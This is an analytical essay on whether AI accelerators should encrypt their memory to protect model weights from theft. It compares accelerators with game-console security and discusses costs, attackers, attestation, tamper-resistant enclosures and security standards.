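A GPU has to support any program, but an accelerator that runs inference with a fixed model uses its memory predictably. Three properties of the model's weights help encryption keep up with the memory.

Model weights rarely change, so the accelerator can keep one version number on the chip for the whole model and increase it each time the operator loads new weights. It doesn't need a counter for each line of memory or a tree to protect the counters. Deterministic encryption also reveals little here, because an observer only sees the same ciphertext repeat when the accelerator rereads the same weights.

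A model's weights are also large, so one check value can cover much more than 128 bytes. A 140 GB model needs another 8.75 GB for 8-byte check values if each covers a 128-byte line, but only 273 MB if each covers 4 KB. If the model has 80 layers and the accelerator keeps one check value per layer, the values take up 640 bytes and easily fit on the chip, where an attacker cannot replay them.

Finally, the accelerator reads the weights in a known order. It can therefore compute a layer's check value as the data arrives:

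T = H(K, C₁, A₁‖v) ⊕ H(K, C₂, A₂‖v) ⊕ …

C₁, C₂, … are the encrypted blocks, A₁, A₂, … are their addresses, v is the model's version number, and H is a hash function with the secret key K. The addresses are needed because, as Xuan and colleagues point out, an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the total if there were no record of their positions.

The drawback is that the accelerator has already used the altered weights by the time it finishes checking a layer, so it would have to hold its output until the check was complete.

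Xuan and colleagues simulated several levels of protection on a model of Google's first TPU, running 13 neural networks with 16 GB of protected memory. An Intel-style design with counters and a tree slowed the chip by 22.0%. Replacing the stored counters with version numbers computed on the chip, as Hua and colleagues had proposed, reduced the slowdown to 10.9%, and using 512-byte blocks instead of 64-byte ones reduced it to 4.3%. With one check value per layer, the slowdown was negligible. These results support using larger blocks, but the simulated chip had a bandwidth of 20 GB/s, less than a thousandth of Rubin's.

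Petrie and Aarne suggest a form of authentication for links between accelerators that needs less computation because the hardware checks only a random sample of the traffic. The same idea would suit model weights, since the accelerator reads them repeatedly. If it checked an unpredictable 1% of the memory lines holding the weights each time it generated a token, an altered line would have about a 1% chance (0.99⁴⁶⁰) of escaping detection over 460 tokens. An attacker who changed the line only occasionally would be harder to catch.

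### Training and text generation

During training, the accelerator updates the weights at every step, along with running averages that guide the next update. It also writes each layer's results to memory and reads them back later to calculate the weight updates. Every write needs a new version number, or an attacker could restore old data. Because the order of work is known in advance, the accelerator can often derive these numbers from the training step and the layer, without storing a counter for each line of memory. It still has to update the check values with every write, so this memory traffic is harder to avoid than it is for fixed weights.

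A model that generates text also changes some of its memory constantly. It stores intermediate results for the earlier words in a conversation in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them, and this cache grows with each new word. As conversations end, the system gives their space to other users in an unpredictable order.

The Xbox 360's whitening values dealt with a similar problem. An accelerator could also number its pages, but it would need longer numbers to avoid the repetition that Miceli exploited. At 8 bytes per 64 KB page, Rubin's 288 GB of memory would need about 35 MB of numbers. That is a lot to keep on the chip, but the accelerator could store them in HBM and protect them with a small integrity tree.

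Numbering pages is not quite enough if the accelerator adds data to a partly filled line, because it would then encrypt two versions of the line with the same number. If it used a pad, anyone who recorded both encrypted versions could combine them to cancel the pad and learn how the data had changed. Direct encryption would reveal only which 16-byte blocks had stayed the same.

### Applying the Xbox 360's selective approach

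The Xbox 360 used three levels of protection for different kinds of memory. An accelerator's needs also vary, but they divide differently.

| Data on the accelerator | How it changes | Protection that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Security firmware and page tables | Small; some parts change often | Encryption, with check values on the chip |
| Weights used to answer questions | Only when the operator loads a model | Encryption, with one check value per layer or large block |
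| Key-value cache | Grows constantly; the system reuses its space | Encryption, with a number for each page |
| Data written during training | At every step | Encryption, with version numbers based on the step |

The approach fits authentication well. The most demanding checks would cover only a small region, as on the console, and the weights could use much lighter ones. The Synopsys engineer says that some chip designers already leave out integrity protection because of its overhead, although security experts generally consider this a risk.

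Selective protection works less well for encryption. Microsoft could leave a console's bulk data in plaintext, but an accelerator's bulk data includes the weights. When a 140 GB model generates text for one user, the accelerator reads nearly all of the weights for each new token. Encrypting only the weights would therefore require almost as many encryption engines as encrypting everything.

Leaving the other data in plaintext could also expose the weights. The main calculation in a layer is a matrix multiplication, Y = XW, where X contains the inputs, W the weights and Y the outputs. An attacker who can read X and Y for enough examples can solve for W. A layer with 8,192 inputs requires 8,192 independent examples, which a long document could supply. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but more examples would improve it. The accelerator keeps some of these intermediate results on the chip,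 where an attacker reading the memory wires cannot see them, but larger ones may have to go to HBM. The Xbox 360 did not have this problem, because a game's pictures and sounds revealed nothing about its encrypted code.

*SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* proposes encrypting only part of the model's data. This reduces the load on the encryption engines, but a thief would still get the unencrypted weights and could try to retrain the missing ones, possibly for much less than the cost of training a new model.

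## Whether accelerators should encrypt: comparing attackers and stakes

By the estimates above, encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take roughly 4% to 11% of its power, as well as some chip area. That is worth paying only if it prevents a larger expected loss:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of a successful attack without memory encryption, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss if the attack succeeds, and C is the cost of the encryption.

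### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a company sells 50 million consoles and there is a 30% chance that someone turns an attack on the memory wires into a cheap modchip. If that happened, one owner in ten would fit the modchip and buy ten fewer games, each worth $7 to the company. The company would lose $70 on each of 5 million consoles, or $350 million in total. If encryption lowers the chance of a modchip to 10%, it reduces the expected loss by $70 million. At $1 per console, encryption would cost $50 million, leaving an expected net saving of $20 million.

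Now suppose an AI developer runs a model on 100,000 accelerators that cost $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total. Encryption adds 3%, or $120 million. A thief who copied the weights would cost the developer $5 billion. In a guarded building, he has a 1% chance of getting them from the accelerators' memory and a 20% chance of getting them some other way. If the two chances are independent, closing the memory route lowers the probability of theft by

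0.01 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

Encryption saves an expected $40 million, a third of what it costs. It becomes worthwhile if the developer doesn't trust whoever runs the building, or if fewer accelerators hold the model.

| Illustrative case | Fall in probability | Loss | Expected saving | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million consoles | 20 points | $350 million | $70 million | $50 million | Yes |
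| 100,000 accelerators, guarded building | 0.8 points | $5 billion | $40 million | $120 million | No |
| 100,000 accelerators, untrusted operator (10% chance through memory) | 8 points | $5 billion | $400 million | $120 million | Yes |
| 5,000 accelerators, guarded building | 0.8 points | $5 billion | $40 million | $6 million | Yes |

Encrypting more accelerators takes more power and circuitry, but the loss from a stolen model does not grow with the number of accelerators, because a small site can hold the same model as a large one. Encryption is therefore easiest to justify at small, exposed sites. A developer could save power by switching it on only at those sites, but the chip maker would still have to build the circuits into every chip.

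The assumption of independence overstates the benefit of encryption, because a thief who finds the memory encrypted will probably put more effort into another route. If he always succeeds there, encryption prevents no thefts.

The company that pays for encryption also may not be the one that loses from a theft. Microsoft paid for the Xbox 360's security engine and collected the game royalties it protected. An accelerator maker would pay to design the engines, while the developer would lose the weights and the public would bear any harm from their misuse. According to Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, NVIDIA began its research on confidential computing for accelerators because one customer asked for it, and a Google representative said that more demand might get the feature added to Google's TPU plans. Customers will ask for enough protection to cover their own losses but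 have less reason to pay for protecting the public. If a theft would also do $50 billion of harm to other people, the 0.8-point reduction in its probability would be worth another $400 million.

### Why one copy is enough

A console maker can tolerate an attack that stays expensive. Microsoft wanted any attack on the Xbox One to cost more than the price of ten games, which made sense because the company lost money only when many owners found an attack worth buying.

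A similar target would do little to protect model weights. If a thief spends $1 million opening one accelerator and gets a model worth billions, it doesn't matter that opening the next would cost another million. Stealing a very large model would cost only a little more. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need four of NVIDIA's Rubin accelerators, so the thief would have to open at least four packages.

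Petrie, Aarne and colleagues recognise this difference in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). They write that a high cost per device is enough protection against some threats, but that against others it would be better to prevent data from leaking "even once". In later work on the same proposal, Petrie and Aarne write that stealing data might require breaking into a single accelerator, whereas escaping a licence that restricts how accelerators are used might require modifying thousands or millions.

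The console precedent therefore fits licence enforcement much better than weight theft. If a government limited what its rivals could do with the accelerators they bought, a rival trying to get around those limits would be like a console owner trying to run unapproved software. It would need to break the protection on many devices, so a high cost per device would deter it.

Console makers can also recover from a break by updating software, banning modified consoles from online play and selling a new model. An AI developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights, although the copy loses commercial value as better models appear. A rival might also want the know-how behind the weights, which memory encryption does not protect. RAND, an American research institute, points out in a later study that developers can centralise and secure their weights, whereas this know-how is spread across code,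 documents, conversations and people.

### Hobbyists and states

The people who broke consoles mostly worked in their spare time or hoped to sell something. Prado describes early sellers, the makers of unlicensed cartridges for Nintendo's first consoles, who sent a voltage spike into the chip that checked for genuine games. The spike shut the chip down before it could reset the console.

Weight thieves could be far better equipped than console hackers. In 2024 RAND published security levels for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the highest level would require. It defines SL5 as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art.

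A state could also afford to practise. Console hackers bought spare consoles for a few hundred dollars each and experimented at home. A hundred accelerators at $40,000 each would cost $4 million, which is little for a national intelligence agency, and its engineers could destroy most of them while learning to open a package without stopping the chip. NVIDIA claims only that the package resists "everyday" tools. No state is known to have attacked a console, so console history doesn't help us judge whether the package would resist a state.

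Unlike a console owner, the thief could not carry out the attack in private. After learning the method, he would have to use it on an accelerator that was running the model, in a building with guards and cameras. If he took the accelerator away, it would lose power and its memory would soon lose the weights. He might slow the loss by chilling the memory, known as a cold boot attack, but he would still have to read the memory chips inside their package before the data faded.

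| | Game console | Accelerator in the developer's own building |
|---|---|---|
| When the serious loss begins | When many owners can afford the attack | With the first stolen copy |
| Likely attackers | Hobbyists, pirates and modchip sellers | Criminals, insiders, rival companies and states |
| Where the attacker can practise | At home, on cheap spares | In a laboratory, on expensive spares |
| Where the final attack takes place | At home | Inside a guarded site |
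| What the maker can do afterwards | Update, ban or replace the console | Little, because nobody can recall the copy |

### When someone else holds the accelerator

The last advantage disappears if the attacker runs the data centre. Jang describes a US government plan to export complete AI systems, including chips, models and data centres, to partner countries. American cloud companies would operate them, but local employees, data-centre operators or the host government could be threats. Developers also use more kinds of hardware than before. By November 2025 Anthropic was running its models on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon accelerators, and Jang argues that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

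Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) describe even more exposed arrangements in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on protecting models while they answer questions. It covers models that run on a customer's own premises or with small providers near their users, where the customer or provider must not be able to see the weights. The model owner then has the same problem as a console maker, because the person who must not read the secret has the hardware that contains it.

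Attestation is supposed to solve this problem, but the way an owner uses it can make things worse. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the owner stores the encrypted weights openly and keeps the key in a separate service. A protected program on the server sends this service a signed attestation and a temporary public key. If the attestation is valid, the service sends back the weights' key, encrypted with the temporary key.

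If the service accepts any genuine accelerator running the approved software, an attacker could buy one, install it in a suitable server at home and run that software unmodified. The attestation would be true, so he would not need to forge it the way the TEE.fail researchers did. If he could reach the key service and the encrypted weights, he would receive a working model in hardware he could attack for as long as he liked. One accelerator, or a few for a large model, might then be enough.

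Resold and smuggled accelerators give attackers the same opportunity, because they still carry the maker's genuine identity keys. Petrie and Aarne think Chinese companies probably already use smuggled chips. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposes security mechanisms in AI chips partly to detect and deter smuggling.

Encrypted memory would help here, since the plaintext inside the package might otherwise be the attacker's easiest target. But releasing keys only to accelerators on a list would be a much cheaper defence for the owner. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which only a chosen set of chips can decrypt a model. The attacker would then need one of the listed accelerators, and would have to get past the security of the guarded building unless he already worked for its operator.

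The key service must also reject retired versions of the protected program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could bring back a version with a known flaw, which is dangerous if the service still accepts it. Xbox 360 hackers did the same with old system software, but a model owner can prevent this by removing the old version from the service's list of approved programs.

### Proposals for tamper-resistant accelerators

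The most detailed proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would add a small, auditable processor that checks how an accelerator is being used, and an enclosure that protects both from tampering. It is mainly meant to let countries or companies prove they are keeping to an agreement about AI, but the same hardware could protect weights.

In the 2024 version, the accelerator's memory sits inside the enclosure. If someone breaches the enclosure, the system wipes its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many tiny fuses across the chip. An enclosure can detect a breach by measuring the electrical properties of a fine conducting mesh in its walls, which change when someone cuts or drills the mesh.

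Petrie and Aarne explain that whether memory needs encryption depends on where designers draw the protected boundary. If the boundary surrounds only the processor chip, they should ideally encrypt everything that leaves the chip, including data bound for HBM. If it surrounds the package, a server or a whole rack, the memory inside can stay unencrypted. Microsoft drew the boundary around the chip because it could not expect console owners to keep a larger enclosure intact.

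Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less adaptation to each accelerator, but an attacker who defeats one reaches every accelerator inside. They also make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and most of the unexpected interruptions had confirmed hardware causes. Opening an enclosure that often for repairs gives an attacker many chances to get inside.

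Heat is another obstacle. The interim report calculates that an H100-sized chip giving off 700 watts through two centimetres of solid copper would run 42°C hotter than the copper's outer surface. Petrie and Aarne put a Blackwell chip at up to 1,200 watts. Designers could run cooling pipes through the enclosure wall, but then they would have to protect the openings.

It is also unclear how well an enclosure would resist a state. The best certified enclosures, sold by IBM and Private Machines, protect small cryptographic processors, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. The 2024 report left open whether a state could break them. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne judged that states probably could, although they could not estimate the cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers among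 the problems still to solve.

Encryption and an enclosure would work well together. A tamper alarm has to destroy the weights before the attacker can read them. Overwriting all 288 GB of a Rubin accelerator's memory at full speed would take at least 13 milliseconds, and the accelerator would need power throughout. If the memory were encrypted, the alarm would only have to erase a key of 16 or 32 bytes, and a small battery or capacitor could power the erasure even after the attacker cut the supply.

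Another proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread thousands of security blocks over an AI chip, each of which would separately check that the chip had permission to run. This would address a weakness that consoles exposed repeatedly. The Xbox 360's reset glitch had to defeat one check and the Xbox One's needed two precise errors, so thousands of checks would be much harder to defeat. The blocks would restrict the chip's use but would not hide the weights in its memory.

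Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in cost for such features, 5% if regulations required them, and 20% if leaders strongly supported them. Electricity is only part of the cost of an accelerator, so memory encryption could plausibly stay within 5%, but it might exceed 2%. Accelerator makers may therefore have little reason to add encryption without regulation or a large customer that insists on it.

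### What AI developers have asked for

AI developers have asked for protection in accelerators, but seldom for encrypted memory specifically. Jang reports that OpenAI called in May 2024 for trusted computing to extend from main processors to accelerators. That same month, Google DeepMind included TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework. At a workshop in October 2025, however, a Google representative said TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Jang finds no public evidence that TPUs or Amazon's accelerators encrypt their memory in hardware.

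Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's requirements for the two highest security levels. The trusted execution environment must resist physical attacks, generate and keep the key that encrypts the weights, and run only signed code that experts have audited. Their preferred design nevertheless leaves plaintext in the accelerator's private memory, as NVIDIA's does. They mention memory encryption as necessary only for accelerators that lack their own confidential computing and have to rely on the server's main processor.

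RAND's first requirement is the strongest argument for encrypting HBM, because an attacker who opened a package would then find only ciphertext in the memory. But designers may meet the requirement in other ways. According to Jang, RAND noted in 2024 that existing accelerators did not meet it.

The SL5 standard's *Security Architecture Overview* instead calls for tamper protection around the processor cores and accelerator memory, where data is in plaintext during computation. It also warns developers to approach chip makers early, since new security hardware takes years to develop. The standard's target is security against states by 2028 or 2029, so any accelerator meant to satisfy it would have to be in design soon.

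### Guards, seals and shielded racks

Most of the standard's protection against physical attack comes from the building. The overview describes entry points that admit one person at a time, shielded racks that block radio emissions, and a rule that people may enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs. The network has no connection to the outside world.

It also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At an illustrative 100 kilobits a second, a thief would need 130 days to extract a 140 GB model, even with control of all the software. Memory encryption offers no such protection against a thief with that control.

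Guards cost little compared with a large fleet of accelerators. The $120 million cost of encryption in the worked example would pay for 200 extra guards at $150,000 a year for four years. A developer would need many of them anyway to prevent sabotage and equipment theft, so having them protect the memory too adds little cost. This is the best argument against encrypting HBM, and it holds as long as the developer can trust the people running the site. The standard addresses that condition through strict vetting, which a company can apply more easily to its own staff than to a foreign operator's.

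Tamper-evident enclosures are cheaper than enclosures that destroy their contents. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. Some older seals can be defeated, but an attacker would struggle to do this on a large share of the accelerators in a data centre without anyone noticing. Seals are therefore a good way to enforce a treaty, but they protect weights poorly, because a thief needs only a few accelerators and an inspector would find the broken seals after the theft.

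### What encrypted memory would leave open

Probing an accelerator's memory is one of many ways to steal a model. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 kinds of attack in the RAND report. Many don't require physical access to the hardware. In one example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company, makes a simple edit that grants permission to use the key service, and decrypts a stored copy of the weights.

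In 2025, attackers had easier options than opening an accelerator's package. In *Security*, a talk from that year, a leader of the project behind the SL5 standard estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, levels meant to stop attackers much weaker than states. Such a developer would reduce its risk more by fixing its accounts and networks than by encrypting HBM. Encrypting HBM should become more worthwhile as those defences improve, because attacks on memory will then make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

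Even an attacker with physical access to the hardware has alternatives to reading its memory directly. Glitching, which Petrie and Aarne describe as the most common physical attack on a secure startup sequence, could bypass an accelerator's memory encryption as it did the consoles'. The attacker might also learn something from side effects that encryption does not hide, such as power use or the timing of memory transfers.

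An accelerator maker that encrypted HBM without hardening its startup code could therefore gain little protection. Encryption is most useful where an untrusted person holds the accelerator and the maker has already made glitching difficult.

### Whether the proposals cite consoles

Writers on accelerator security say little about consoles. Jang does not mention them, and neither do Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Petrie and Aarne draw on cryptographic processors for evidence that enclosures work, on nuclear inspections for ways to detect tampering, and on the Volkswagen emissions scandal for an idea of how many employees a company can involve in a deception.

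CNAS draws on games, but its example is cheating on PCs rather than console design. CNAS (2024) notes that many multiplayer games now rely on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can report what software a computer has started. It argues from this that governing AI chips through their hardware is a familiar idea and does not require secret monitoring. The later CNAS report repeats the example and adds Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in iPhones and Macs.

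These examples support the claim that ordinary customers will accept security hardware. They provide less evidence of how well such hardware holds up when its owner attacks it for years, and consoles have a longer public record of that. Petrie and Aarne argue that a system is secure enough if breaking it costs most attackers more than they would gain. Microsoft had applied the same test to the Xbox One more than a decade earlier.
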